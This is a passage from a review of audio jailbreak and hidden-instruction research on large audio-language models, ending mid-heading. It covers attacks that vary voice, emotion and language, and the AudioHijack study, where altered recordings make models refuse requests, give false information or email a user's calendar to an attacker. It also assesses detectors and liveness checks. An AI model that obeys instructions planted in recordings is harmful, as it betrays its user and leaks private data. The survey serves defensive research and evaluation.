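*Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* reports a much larger effect. The researchers gave ten open models 100 harmful requests as speech, with no typed text and no added defense. They made 20 versions of each request, varying the language, accent, emotion, age, gender and speed, and counted an attack as successful if any version drew an unsafe answer. The success rate was 45.8%, compared with 7.1% for the default voice alone. When they instead made the 20 versions by editing the signal, for example by adding noise, echo or compression, the rate was 22.3%.

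These results are consistent with JALMBench, which measured the average success rate for each voice, whereas the newer study measured the worst case over many voices. Suppose a model is given four harmful requests, each in the same four voices, and each voice gets an unsafe answer to only one request, a different one for each voice. Every voice then has a success rate of 25%, so switching voices doesn't change the average. But an attacker who tries all four voices on each request has a success rate of 100%.

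The worst case can be high even when each version rarely works. If every try has the same chance *p* of success, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *N* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

With *p* = 0.071 and *N* = 20, this is 1 − 0.929²⁰, or about 77%.

Audio Flamingo 3 gave unsafe answers to 22% of requests in the default voice. Twenty independent tries at that rate would succeed at least once for 99% of requests, but the observed figure was 55%. It was lower because the tries are not independent. They put the same request to the same model, which tends to fail on the same requests each time, as Qwen2-Audio did when Yang and colleagues asked it each question five times.

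The table gives the results for five of the ten models.

| Model | Default voice | Any of 20 signal edits | Any of 20 voices and languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 22% | 62% | 55% |
| Voxtral Small | 19% | 40% | 66% |
| Phi-4 | 2% | 13% | 53% |
| Fun-Audio-Chat | 0% | 3% | 44% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 0% | 1% | 24% |
| Average of all ten | 7.1% | 22.3% | 45.8% |

Something about the new voices and languages mattered for Fun-Audio-Chat and Qwen3-Omni, which refused well in the default voice. The number of tries can't explain the difference between the last two columns, since both allowed 20. Random word choice can't explain it either, because the researchers had each model pick its most likely next token every time, so replaying an identical recording should have produced the same answer.

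The higher success rate may have come mainly from the change of language. Only 283 of the 2,000 recordings were in English, and 100 of those used the default voice. The other 1,717 were translations into nine languages, which changed the words as well as the voice, whereas the signal edits left every request in English. The study therefore doesn't show how much 20 English-speaking voices would have raised the rate. The researchers published the mix of languages, accents and emotions among the successful versions, but they warn that it doesn't show which feature caused a success.

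JALMBench's plain requests succeeded less often on average when translated from English into any of nine other languages, with rates from 6.5% in Russian to 18.9% in Chinese. Peng and colleagues suspect that the models had too little training in these languages. If so, some of the apparent safety comes from models misunderstanding the requests. Yet Qwen2-Audio's rate rose from 7.3% in English to 27.2% in Portuguese, and that of VITA-1.5, another open model, rose from 14.6% in English to 31.7% in Chinese. An attacker who can choose the language for each model can exploit these increases.

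The newer study used a speech recognizer to check that its recordings were intelligible, and remade those with too many errors. Garbled speech is therefore an unlikely explanation for the results, though the check doesn't show that all ten models understood every language.

MOSS-Audio-4B had the lowest worst-case rate of the ten models, at 12%, but it also refused 56% of harmless requests, compared with an average of 17.1%.

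Trying many voices was also slow, taking about 75 seconds per request on the researchers' equipment, including making the recordings and grading the answers. A plain request took about 3 seconds. Rewriting the request as role-play took 12 seconds and succeeded 37.6% of the time with a single recording. An attacker with little time would probably reword the request instead of trying different voices.

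### The same words in different moods

Emotion is easier to isolate, because an actor or a synthesizer can keep the words the same. In *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2025) made 8,320 recordings of 520 harmful requests. They used a neutral tone and three strengths each of anger, disgust, fear, happiness and sadness, and kept the speaker's characteristics fixed. At least three listeners checked each recording and had to agree on the emotion and its strength.

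The effect varied greatly among the ten models. Qwen2.5-Omni gave unsafe answers to less than 0.4% of requests in every emotion. MiniCPM-o 2.6, another open model, gave them to 3.3% of neutral requests and 8.0% of angry ones. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the rate ranged from 2.8% for anger to 4.8% for disgust. No emotion was the most dangerous for every model, so a developer can't test one emotion and assume the others are safer.

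Most of MiniCPM-o's increase came from strong anger, which raised its rate to 16.9%, or 88 of 520 requests. Mild and moderate anger left it below 4%. Feng and colleagues nonetheless conclude that moderate emotion is often the most dangerous, but their evidence is weak. They compared the three strengths only for each model's worst emotion, and moderate emotion had the highest rate in five of the ten models. Some of those differences were tiny. Qwen2-Audio gave 12, 18 and 13 unsafe answers out of 520 at the three strengths.

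The study checked that people could hear the right words, but not that the models understood them equally well in each mood. SALMONN-7B failed to refuse 87% of the spoken requests but gave unsafe answers to only 28%, and it also gave many irrelevant replies in the tests by Yang and colleagues. Its lower unsafe rate for fearful speech could therefore mean that it understood that speech less well.

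### Choosing a style for each request

*StyleBreak* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) varied the speaker's age and gender as well as emotion, and tested four open models: Qwen2-Audio, Qwen2.5-Omni, MERaLiON and Ultravox. With the words fixed, emotional delivery raised the attack success rate by an average of 9.1 points. The success rate was 13.3 points higher for elderly voices than for children's voices, and 8.3 points higher for male voices than for female ones.

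Li and colleagues infer that the models are more robust to high-pitched voices. A simpler possibility is that the models understood those voices less well, and they report no test with harmless requests that would rule this out. The gender result also doesn't match JALMBench, where male and female voices had nearly the same average. Nor does it match the *RedVox* tests with real speakers, in which Savoldi and colleagues found no consistent gender bias.

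In the main experiment, the researchers reworded the requests in emotional language, varied the voice, and then trained a small program to choose a style suited to each request. The table shows the attack success rate as they added each part, with three tries per request.

| Version | Qwen2-Audio | Qwen2.5-Omni | MERaLiON | Ultravox | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain speech | 10.0% | 0.0% | 4.0% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
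| Emotional wording | 15.3% | 7.0% | 20.5% | 5.4% | 12.1% |
| Emotional wording, varied voices | 17.2% | 9.6% | 35.1% | 14.8% | 19.2% |
| Style chosen for each request | 30.5% | 22.2% | 37.8% | 16.9% | 26.9% |

The total rise is about 22 points, and each step adds about a third of it. The first third comes from changing the words, so it isn't an effect of voice. The last third comes from matching the style to the request, which helps because the most effective style differed from one request to another, as in the example of four requests and four voices. A style that works poorly on average may still be the best for a particular request.

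The size of the rise also depends on how the answers are judged. The table uses a classifier to detect whether a model directly answered the harmful request. On a second measure, whether the answer broke a safety policy, the average also starts at 4.5% but reaches only 16.6%. The attack clearly raised the rate on both measures, but its effect on harmful content was smaller than the table suggests.

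### Two languages in one sentence

Many bilingual people switch languages mid-sentence, which linguists call code-switching. In *SpeechJBB*, Ceccatelli, Jeon and Adelani (2026) tested whether this weakens refusals. They translated 100 harmful requests into French, German, Italian and Spanish, and made mixed versions for all ten pairs of these four languages and English. A native or near-native speaker of all five languages checked the sentences and recordings. All the recordings used the same synthetic voice, so differences between speakers could not affect the results.

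Across nine models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the average attack success rate was 16.39% for requests in a single language, 17.01% for English mixed with another language, and 20.92% for mixes of two languages other than English. The first two figures are too close to distinguish reliably, but the third is clearly higher. The share of outright refusals changed more, falling from 81.5% for one language to 69.8% for pairs without English.

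Ceccatelli and colleagues did control for comprehension. They made matching versions of 100 harmless requests and counted how often the models carried them out. The share fell from 70.9% for requests in one language to 55.7% for requests that mixed two languages other than English, and off-topic replies rose from 4.6% to 16.7%. The models therefore understood mixed speech less well, which alone should have reduced the number of harmful answers. That number rose, so misunderstanding can't explain the result.

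SALMONN was the exception. Its attack success rate fell from 24.8% to 10.7% in the pairs without English, but it carried out only 12.7% of the harmless requests in those pairs.

It is less certain that mixing languages caused the increase. English was usually the language in which the models were safest, and the 16.39% average includes it, while the 20.92% average doesn't. If the success rate in English had been zero, the other four languages would have averaged

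16.39 × 5 / 4 ≈ 20.5%

on their own, almost the same as the mixed pairs. The English rate was presumably above zero, so mixing probably added something, but part of the 4.5-point difference comes from leaving out English. Either explanation is a problem for safeguards developed mainly in English.

### Speakers who are not attacking anything

Unlike an attacker who can try 20 voices, most people have only one, so it matters to them how the model treats that voice compared with others. A model could have a high worst-case rate and still be fair, as in the example where attacks succeeded 25% of the time in every voice. It could also resist attackers reasonably well while treating people with one accent worse than everyone else.

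A model can treat speakers unequally by wrongly refusing some speakers' harmless requests more often, or by being more likely to give some speakers a dangerous answer. Feng and colleagues note that people acting in good faith can trigger unsafe replies. For example, a distressed person might ask about something dangerous without meaning to get around a safeguard. If the model is less careful when a speaker sounds distressed, it is more likely to give an unsafe reply when that reply could be especially harmful.

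*AOR-Bench* (2026) measured how often models wrongly refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Qwen3-Omni refused 49.8% of them in a male voice and 41.8% in a female voice, with the same words and background sounds. The difference was similar for MiMo-V2-Omni (48.1% and 41.7%). The effect of emotion was inconsistent. Qwen3-Omni refused happy and fearful speakers less often than neutral ones, while Gemini 2.5 refused them slightly more often. A man and a woman asking the same borderline question should get the same answer, though refusal rates would be much lower in ordinary conversation because these requests were chosen to be difficult.

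Evidence about accents is more reassuring so far. Savoldi and colleagues found a statistically significant bias against non-native speakers of English in six of the eight models they tested, but the effect was negligible in most of them. They used real speakers, whereas most of the larger accent effects in JALMBench came from synthetic voices and older models.

Models can also be unfair in ways unrelated to refusing dangerous requests. In *VoxSafeBench*, Wang and colleagues tested whether a speaker's gender, emotion or background influenced choices that should not depend on them. The models responded fairly only 7.4% of the time with human recordings and 4.5% with synthetic ones.

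To find such faults, a developer needs separate results for each group of speakers, on harmless requests as well as harmful ones. A model that misunderstands an accent can appear safer for speakers with that accent, even though it serves them worst.

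## Hidden instructions in recordings: the AudioHijack study

An attacker who tries out different voices is still the person making the request. A third party has to reach the model through audio that someone else supplies. In April 2026, Chen and colleagues published tests of such an attack, which they call AudioHijack, in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models*. (A different Chen led the work on *The Alignment Curse*.)

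Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarize a recording of a meeting, and one of the participants has altered the recording. It sounds normal to the user, but the assistant looks up the user's calendar and emails the entries to that participant.

An altered recording could reach an assistant when a user uploads a video or podcast from the web, or when a participant in an online meeting sends altered sound to an assistant that is taking notes. Some agents also fetch audio from messages and web pages by themselves. The agent may then act on a recording before anyone has listened to it, so it hardly matters whether a person could hear the change.

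*Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs* (2023) demonstrated the idea on two open models, with changes that people could hear. In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025) made Qwen2-Audio produce commands, such as one to delete calendar events, and also played their sounds through the air. But in those tests the model received no user request that could compete with the noise. Chen and colleagues wanted recordings that would work whatever the user asked.

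### Ordinary actions for the wrong person

Refusal training does little to stop this attack. An instruction to email a calendar is harmful only when it doesn't come from the calendar's owner, and the words are the same either way. One misbehavior that Chen and colleagues tested was refusing an ordinary request, and making a model refuse more readily doesn't protect against that.

A better rule would be to treat recordings as material to work on and never as a source of instructions. Models already do this to some extent. *Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on documents containing planted instructions, presented once as text and once as synthetic speech. GPT-Audio-Mini carried out the planted instruction in 27.3% of the text tests but only 1.3% of the speech tests. For Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, the rates were 50.5% and 15.8%. Both models still answered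 more than 90% of questions about the spoken documents correctly, so they had understood the speech.

The researchers suggest that models learn to follow instructions mainly from text and to treat audio as something to transcribe or describe. If so, the advantage may not last, because a voice assistant has to take instructions by voice. Zhang and colleagues found a similar risk with images. After they trained three models to follow harmless instructions written in images, the success rate of instructions planted in images rose by 13 to 19 percentage points.

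A model that resists spoken instructions planted in a recording may also still be vulnerable to adversarial changes to the audio. Hou, He and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Audio Language Models to Audio Injection*, added audible instructions to recordings and found a gap of more than 90 points between the most and least resistant of five models. Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal resisted these instructions well, yet AudioHijack worked on it. This is probably because a model can recognize and ignore a spoken instruction, whereas an adversarial perturbation acts directly on the model's calculations to make the attacker's chosen reply more probable.

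### Thirteen models and unfamiliar requests

Chen and colleagues tried to induce six kinds of misbehavior in 13 open end-to-end speech models. A hijacked model might claim it couldn't hear the recording, refuse an ordinary request, give false information, pass on a link to a fraudulent website, take on a different identity or misuse its tools. The researchers had white-box access to every model. They prepared each recording using one set of user requests and tested it with 100 others, some typed and some spoken.

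Average success rates ranged from 79% to 96%. An attempt counted as a success only if the model behaved as the attacker intended. Three AI judges decided this for the first five misbehaviors. For tool misuse, the action had to run with the right details.

The 13,000 attempts for the first five misbehaviors came from only 130 altered recordings, each tried with 100 requests. The study is therefore very good evidence that one recording can work with many different requests, but weaker evidence of how much results vary between recordings.

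The length of the user's request had little effect on the attack's success rate, though the rate fell slightly when a spoken request was long. The length of the recording mattered more. When the researchers altered a short stretch of each recording, the success rate on Gemma-3n, the smallest model tested, fell from 97% for one-minute recordings to 58% for ten-minute ones. Longer recordings offer limited protection, because altering a longer stretch raised the rate for ten-minute recordings to 89%.

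The attack was less successful on SpeechGPT, working between 15% and 42% of the time depending on the misbehavior, compared with an average above 90% for the other models. SpeechGPT converts sound into discrete tokens from a vocabulary of only 1,000, and Chen and colleagues think this leaves an attacker too few ways to alter the sound. This fits the idea that tokens can discard small perturbations. But GLM-4-Voice and VITA-Audio also use discrete tokens, from vocabularies of more than 16,300, and the attack worked well on both. If a small vocabulary does protect a model, it probably does so by discarding detail that the model also needs to understand speech.

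Three of the models could use tools. The researchers gave them tools for searching the web, downloading a file, reading a calendar and sending an email. The table shows how often the attack got each model to complete an action when the hidden instruction was in ordinary language.

| Action | Ultravox | Phi-4-Multimodal | Voxtral-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the web | 100% | 91% | 91% |
| Download a file | 86% | 78% | 89% |
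| Read the calendar, then email it | 95% | 83% | 59% |

The last action is the most worrying because it takes two steps, and the second depends on the result of the first. The attacker doesn't know what is in the calendar, but the model can read the entries and copy them into the email.

VITA-Audio and LLaMA-Omni sometimes gave the attacker's false information and then corrected it in the following sentences. A user who listened to the end would have heard the correction, but software that acted on the first sentence would have acted on false information.

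### How noticeable the changes are

AudioHijack alters audible sound in a way that resembles the natural echo of a room. News reports described the attack as inaudible, but it does not use ultrasound. Whether it stays hidden depends on whether a listener would notice anything wrong with the sound.

Chen and colleagues answered it with calculations. One of their measures compares the power of the recording with the power of the change:

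signal-to-noise ratio = 10 log₁₀ (power of the altered recording / power of the change)

The averages were 29.3 decibels for speech, 28.6 for other sounds and 30.1 for music. At 30 decibels, the change has a thousandth of the recording's power. The hidden commands that Yuan and colleagues put in songs in 2018 had up to about 4% of the song's power, even in the quieter versions.

However, the researchers compared the altered recordings with copies of the originals to which they had added echo, not with the originals themselves. The calculation therefore leaves out the echo, which may be the easiest part of the change to hear. It shows that an altered recording is close to a normal recording made in an echoing room, but not that it is close to the recording the attacker started with.

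That may be enough for the attacker, because someone who has never heard the original can't compare the two, and people are used to some echo in recordings. Someone who knows the original, such as a podcast's producer, would be more likely to notice.

The altered recordings didn't perfectly match even the echoing copies, scoring 3.16 out of a maximum of about 4.5 on PESQ, a standard estimate of how listeners would rate speech quality. By this measure, AudioHijack clearly improves on simpler ways of adding the perturbation, which scored 2.23 and 1.18. However, the researchers compared those versions with the untouched originals instead of the echoing copies.

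No people took part in the study, so Christian goes well beyond its evidence in calling the sounds "completely undetectable to the human ear" in *The Quiet Place*, an article for the news site Futurism. The disguised "Call 911" command of 2016 showed that researchers can misjudge what strangers will hear. A listening test with people who don't know what to expect would be cheap and would settle the matter much better than any calculation.

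### Hosted versions from Microsoft and Mistral

The researchers also tried their recordings on three models that run on company servers: Phi-4-Multimodal on Microsoft's Azure service, and Voxtral Mini and Voxtral Small from Mistral. They prepared the recordings using open copies of Phi-4-Multimodal and Voxtral Mini, without knowing exactly how the hosted versions presented tools to the model. The table gives the success rates.

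| Misbehavior | Phi-4-Multimodal | Voxtral Mini | Voxtral Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming not to hear the recording | 88% | 97% | 57% |
| Refusing an ordinary request | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| False information | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Fraudulent link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Different identity | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Misuse of tools | 58% | 65% | 41% |

These rates are higher than an attacker should expect from untested recordings, because the researchers sent only attacks that had already worked on the open copy, 50 for each misbehavior. On the open Voxtral-Mini, attempts at tool misuse succeeded about 86% of the time. If attempts that failed there would also have failed on the hosted version, the overall rate would be 0.86 × 0.65, or about 56%. But an attacker can test recordings on the open copy first, and then the rates in the table apply.

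Voxtral Small uses the same audio encoder as Voxtral-Mini but a different and much larger language model, which the researchers did not use in preparing the recordings. The attack still got it to misuse tools 41% of the time. The model rarely reproduced a fraudulent link, probably because one wrong character breaks the link.

All three are hosted versions or close relatives of open models, so the attackers knew most or all of the internals. The study therefore doesn't show that AudioHijack works on a closed model such as GPT-Live or Gemini. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their recordings transfer poorly between unrelated models, as perturbations for speech recognizers did in 2020. They also tested the models directly rather than in a phone or a finished app.

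The researchers reported the problem to Microsoft and Mistral before publication, according to CyberInsider's *AI assistants can be hijacked and manipulated by inaudible sounds*. Mistral didn't answer IEEE Spectrum's request for comment. Microsoft thanked the researchers but pointed out, in a statement that Christian quotes, that the study used "controlled, direct interactions with the model itself". It added that developers can put further protections around a model. Microsoft's statement describes the study's limits fairly, but it leaves much of the work of protecting models to developers, who would need to know that a recording can take control of the model.

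Closed models may be vulnerable to cruder attacks. In *Piggybacking on Perception*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who plays disguised instructions while the user is speaking and who knows nothing about the model's internals. The attack succeeded 49% of the time on average across 11 models and reached 69% on Gemini 3 Pro. The tests used simulated tools in a sandbox, so they show that the models chose the attacker's action but not that a finished product would have carried it out.

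News coverage appears to contain no case of anyone using hidden audio instructions against a real user. The OECD, an international organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs an incident monitor that lists AudioHijack as an "AI incident". But the text of the entry, *Researchers Demonstrate Inaudible Audio Attacks That Hijack AI Voice Assistants* (2026), is AI-generated and describes only the laboratory demonstration. In *Hey Siri, Are You Listening to the Music or Taking Orders?*, the newsletter writer Kingsley (2026) found that the documented use of hidden sound on the public was for advertising. Phone apps listened for inaudible codes to track what people watched and where they shopped.

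The lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring, because a victim who noticed a strange reply or an email they hadn't sent would have little reason to blame a recording they had played earlier.

### Warnings, self-review and detectors

Chen and colleagues tried several defenses, most of them adapted from work on text. The simplest warned the model by adding examples of normal and hijacked conversations to its prompt. For four of the six misbehaviors, this lowered the attack's success rate on Voxtral-Mini by less than 7 percentage points. The recordings had been prepared without the warning, so an attacker who accounted for it could presumably succeed more often.

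The researchers then asked the model to judge whether its own reply matched the user's request. This check caught 28% of attacks and wrongly flagged 4% of normal replies. It did better on obviously malicious replies, but caught almost none of the attacks that made the model refuse a request or claim that it couldn't hear, since such replies look like ordinary failures.

Even a 4% false-alarm rate is high if attacks are rare. If 100 of every 100,000 recordings were altered, self-review would catch 28 of them and raise about 4,000 false alarms.

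Another defense looked at the model's logits, the scores from which it calculates how probable each next token is. The researchers hid part of the recording from the model and measured how much its predictions changed. If *p* is the distribution of predictions with the full recording and *q* the distribution with part of it hidden, the measure is

*D* = KL(*p* ‖ *q*) + KL(*q* ‖ *p*)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The hope was that an adversarial perturbation would be fragile, so that hiding part of it would change the predictions in an unusual way.

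Given one altered and one normal recording, the method would pick out the altered one 71% to 85% of the time, depending on how much of the recording the researchers hid, compared with 50% for guessing. But when they set it to miss the same share of attacks as the share of normal recordings it wrongly flagged, both rates were between 21% and 36%. At 21%, the same 100,000 recordings would produce 79 correct alarms and about 21,000 false ones.

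The researchers also tried distorting the whole recording slightly, for example by filtering it, and comparing the model's predictions before and after. With each of the four distortions, this method ranked pairs correctly less than 60% of the time. The idea had worked on earlier perturbations, but the original method compares transcripts, so this result doesn't test it. Chen and colleagues compared logits instead because these models write replies rather than transcripts, and they suspect that logits are too unstable for the purpose.

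The best detector examined the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the input influences the next word. AudioHijack draws attention away from the user's request and toward the recording. The detector, a simple classifier trained on this difference, caught 93% of attacks, and 98% of its alarms were correct.

That second figure depends on how common attacks were in the test. If half of the test recordings were altered, the detector wrongly flagged about 2% of the normal ones. Among the 100,000 recordings, it would then catch 93 attacks and raise about 1,900 false alarms. The detector does far better than self-review, but it raises too many false alarms for a system that blocks every recording it flags. That number might be acceptable for a system that asks the user a question instead.

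An adaptive attacker can also weaken the detector. When the researchers made recordings that shifted attention less, the detector caught only 69% of attacks and 90% of its alarms were correct, while the attack's success rate fell by no more than 10 percentage points. The detector also needs access to the model's internals, so the company running the model could use it, but a developer who only sends requests to a hosted model could not.

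### Asking the user first

Chen and colleagues found that Voxtral-Mini completed the calendar theft less often than the other two models because it frequently asked the user to confirm before sending the email, which stopped the attack. The researchers had not added this behavior as a defense, and it was unreliable, since the theft still succeeded in 59% of attempts.

A developer can make confirmation reliable by building it into the software that carries out the action, so that a hijacked model cannot send an email without the user's approval. The screen should show the actual address and text of the email, because a summary written by a hijacked model could be false. A tap is safer than a spoken "yes", which a recording could supply.

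Confirmation works however the attacker altered the sound, but it is inconvenient, especially for people who use voice because their hands or eyes are busy. People who have to approve everything soon approve without reading, so it makes sense to ask only when an action would be hard to undo or would send private information to someone else. In the calendar theft, the assistant could read the calendar freely and ask only before sending the email. Web searches are harder because few users would put up with confirming each one, but a search also sends text to an outside company, and the attack triggered searches more reliably than any other action.

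Liu and colleagues suggest a narrower use, in which the assistant asks for a second confirmation when a command seems to have come from another speaker. They warn that this would still be a burden where several people are talking.

Confirmation can't help when the harm is in the reply itself, as with false information or a fraudulent link. An agent that works while its owner is away also has nobody to ask. It could hold the email until the owner returns, or work without its email tool while it handles recordings from strangers. Removing the tool would prevent the theft even if the recording had completely hijacked the model, but the agent could no longer summarize a stranger's recording and email the summary in one step.

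## Checking that a live person is speaking

A liveness check tests whether a sound came from a person speaking at the microphone or from a loudspeaker. It can run in the background, whereas asking the user to confirm an action interrupts them every time. The television advert that woke Google Home, the commands disguised as noise, the altered songs and the ultrasonic commands all came from loudspeakers, so a reliable check would block them all without having to detect what was wrong with each one.

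### Telling a mouth from a loudspeaker

The simplest checks look for traces that a loudspeaker leaves in the sound. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2024) explain in their survey, *Comprehensive Security Overview, Challenges, and Future Directions of Voice-Controlled Systems*, that a loudspeaker's circuits distort speech in ways that a trained classifier can recognize. But walls and furniture absorb some pitches and reflect others, so the same loudspeaker can leave different traces in different rooms. Another survey, *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications* (2023), criticizes earlier checks of recorded sound for depending heavily on the surroundings and on how the user moves.

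Other checks look for signs of a human body, such as breath or the movement of the mouth. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *A Continuous Liveness Detection for Voice Authentication on Smart Devices*, describe a system called VoiceGesture that senses the mouth with reflected sound. While the user speaks, the device plays a steady tone too high for most people to hear and records its reflections. Lips moving toward the microphone raise the pitch of the reflected tone, and lips moving away lower it. This is the Doppler effect, which also changes the pitch of a passing siren. If the tone has frequency *f*, the lips move at speed *v* at an angle *θ* to the direction of the microphone, and sound travels at speed *c*, the change in frequency is proportional to

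*f* × *v* cos *θ* / *c*

A loudspeaker's diaphragm only moves back and forth. A person's lips, jaw and tongue move in several directions at once, which spreads the reflections over a wider range of frequencies. VoiceGesture compares this pattern with one the user recorded during setup.

In tests on phones with 21 people, VoiceGesture was right 99.3% of the time when users spoke a fixed phrase. The attacks included 600 attempts by people who imitated the user's mouth movements after studying them on video. Accuracy was 97.7% when users could say anything, which is closer to a conversation. The evidence for smart speakers is limited, because only one person took part and never stood more than a meter away. At one meter, accuracy fell to 42% with a single microphone but stayed above 98% when several were combined.

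### How ArrayID uses several microphones

Many smart speakers already have a ring of microphones, called an array. In *Your Microphone Array Retains Your Identity*, Meng, Li and colleagues (2022) used the small differences between these microphones as a liveness check called ArrayID.

Their starting point is that sound weakens as it travels. Suppose a sound leaves its source with strength *s* and travels a distance *d*ₖ to microphone *k*. If α measures how quickly the air absorbs it and *C* is a constant, the microphone receives

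*y*ₖ = *C* *s* e^(−α*d*ₖ)

Taking logarithms gives log *y*ₖ = log (*C* *s*) − α*d*ₖ. The first term is the same for every microphone, so the spread of the values across the ring, measured by their standard deviation, is

spread of log *y* = α × spread of *d*

When a person walks around a ring of microphones, some microphones get closer and others get farther away, but the spread of the distances hardly changes. In a simulation, the spread varied by less than a thousandth of a centimeter with six microphones, but ranged from 0 to about 7 centimeters with two. A ring should therefore give a steady measurement even if the user moves.

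This explains why the measurement is stable, but not why a person and a loudspeaker give different results, since the model treats both as single points. According to Meng and colleagues, the results differ because a mouth and a loudspeaker emit sound from surfaces of different shapes, so the sound reaches the ring in slightly different patterns. Only experiments can show whether the difference is large enough to be useful. ArrayID combines this measurement with two other descriptions of the sound and uses a small neural network to decide whether the speaker is live.

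### From accuracy to false alarms

Twenty people spoke commands such as "What is my schedule for tomorrow?" from 0.6 to 2.4 meters away. The researchers then played the recordings from the same positions through 14 devices, including phones, tablets, a laptop and portable loudspeakers. This produced 10,241 samples of live speech and 22,539 of playback. The researchers trained ArrayID on half of the samples, tested it on the other half, and then swapped the halves. ArrayID correctly classified 99.84% of the samples as live speech or playback.

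That figure combines two kinds of error. ArrayID accepted 13 of the playbacks and rejected 40 of the live commands. The rate of false alarms is

40 / 10,241 × 1,000 ≈ 3.9 per thousand ordinary commands

A household that gives 20 commands a day would have one wrongly rejected about every 13 days, which most people would probably accept.

This result required an average of 263 training commands from each user, or about 13 minutes of speech, as well as playbacks of the same users. With 51 commands per user, or about two and a half minutes of speech, accuracy was 99.14%. The published figures imply about 15 false alarms per thousand commands in that case. ArrayID also accepted 0.58% of playbacks, and 4.14% of those from the loudspeaker it handled worst.

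The table shows how accuracy changed in harder conditions.

| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Known users, original conditions | 99.84% |
| A different room | 99.30% |
| Speaker walking | 98.2% |
| Background noise at 45 decibels | 98.8% |
| Background noise at 65 decibels | 86.3% |
| Users who had supplied no recordings | 92.97% |

For most of these conditions, the paper doesn't report how many of the errors were false alarms. If ArrayID misclassified live speech and playback equally often, it would reject about 70 of every thousand commands from new users, or more than one a day in the same household. In the loudest noise, the same assumption gives 137 false alarms per thousand. Without any training recordings, accuracy for one participant fell to 74.53%, so visitors could have a much worse experience than the people who set up the device.

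The researchers used development boards instead of commercial smart speakers, whose manufacturers don't give users the raw audio from each microphone. They tested only one person again after 24 and 48 hours, and accuracy was above 98% both times. This is weak evidence that the check would still work after several months or when the user has a cold.

### Unfamiliar places and determined attackers

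Tests on ReMASC, a public collection of recordings, are less encouraging. The recordings were made with four microphone arrays outdoors, in two enclosed spaces and in a moving car. In *Multi-Channel Replay Speech Detection using Acoustic Maps*, Neri and Virtanen (2026) compared several detectors by equal error rate, the error rate when a detector is set so that the percentage of attacks it misses equals the percentage of live speech it wrongly flags. The best rates were between about 5% and 14%, depending on the array, and rose to between 14% and 24% for an environment missing from the training data. At those higher rates, a device would reject 140 to 240 of every thousand ordinary commands.

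Meng and colleagues reported 97.78% accuracy for ArrayID on part of the same collection. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the studies used different parts of the collection and different measures. Accuracy can also overstate how well a detector works when most samples are attacks. About 83% of the full ReMASC collection is playback, so a device that rejected every command would be about 83% accurate. ArrayID's accuracy was well above that, but the later study suggests that a manufacturer shouldn't expect 3.9 false alarms per thousand in every home.

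Unfamiliar microphones are easier to deal with than unfamiliar rooms. Neri and Virtanen (2025), in *Impact of Microphone Array Mismatches to Learning-based Replay Speech Detection*, found that accuracy fell sharply when they moved a detector to a different array, but that ten minutes of recordings from the new array could restore it. A manufacturer could do this once for each product, but not for every room where customers put it.

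Another weakness is that these checks were tested mainly at short range. VoiceGesture's smart-speaker test stopped at one meter and ArrayID's main tests stopped at 2.4 meters, but an attacker may be able to play a command from across a large room.

The hardest question is what an adaptive attacker could do. Meng and colleagues tested an attack designed to defeat single-microphone checks, in which the playback compensates for the loudspeaker's characteristic sound. ArrayID caught between 92.74% and 100% of these attacks, depending on the loudspeaker. It also caught all 100 attempts that used noise-like commands, but a check that misses 3% of such attempts would still catch all 100 about 5% of the time.

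None of these attacks targeted ArrayID. Neri and Virtanen argue that differences between the microphones' recordings are hard to counterfeit, which is an advantage over checking a single recording. But ArrayID's final decision comes from a neural network, which is vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. An attacker only needs to make the network classify a loudspeaker as a human mouth, not reproduce the sound of one perfectly. *A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2023) also concludes that current defenses are not fully immune to advanced attacks.

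Regular retraining could help ArrayID keep up with changes in a user's voice. Meng and colleagues suggest retraining it automatically on everyday commands, but they acknowledge that an attacker might then corrupt the training data.

### Current synthetic speech

ArrayID's tests used recordings of real people, but an attacker can now synthesize a convincing copy of someone's voice. In principle, this shouldn't affect a liveness check much, because the attacker still has to play the synthetic speech through a loudspeaker.

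*ReplayFactor* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this. The researchers played speech from 22 recent synthesizers through nine loudspeakers and recorded it on eight phones and two pairs of smart glasses. Their classifier, which did not use differences between microphones, correctly identified 96.95% of the recordings from synthesizers that were not in its training data. The figure fell to 83.00% for unfamiliar devices and 73.75% when both were new. Unfamiliar devices therefore reduced the classifier's accuracy more than unfamiliar synthesizers did.

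An ordinary liveness check might do somewhat better than these figures, because the classifier was scored as correct only when it recognized a recording as both synthetic and replayed. But He and colleagues did not report how often it wrongly flagged live speech in this test. On a separate English collection with unfamiliar conditions, its equal error rate was 3.05%, or about 30 false alarms per thousand live recordings.

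Detecting synthetic speech in a file is a different task, because the audio may never have been played through a loudspeaker. *VoxENES 2026* (Sharma and Wang, 2026) tested eight existing detectors on synthetic speech from ten modern systems. The best had an equal error rate of 28.98%, and most did about as well as guessing or worse.

Playing synthetic speech aloud can make it harder to recognize as synthetic. In *Replay Attacks Against Audio Deepfake Detection* (Müller, Kawa and colleagues, 2025), playing and re-recording the speech raised the best detector's equal error rate from 4.7% to 18.2%. Retraining the detector to allow for room acoustics reduced the rate to about 11%. Playback hides some of the evidence that a voice is synthetic but adds evidence of the playback itself, so a system exposed to both synthetic and replayed speech would benefit from checking for each.

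### Where a spoken-dialogue model could use the check

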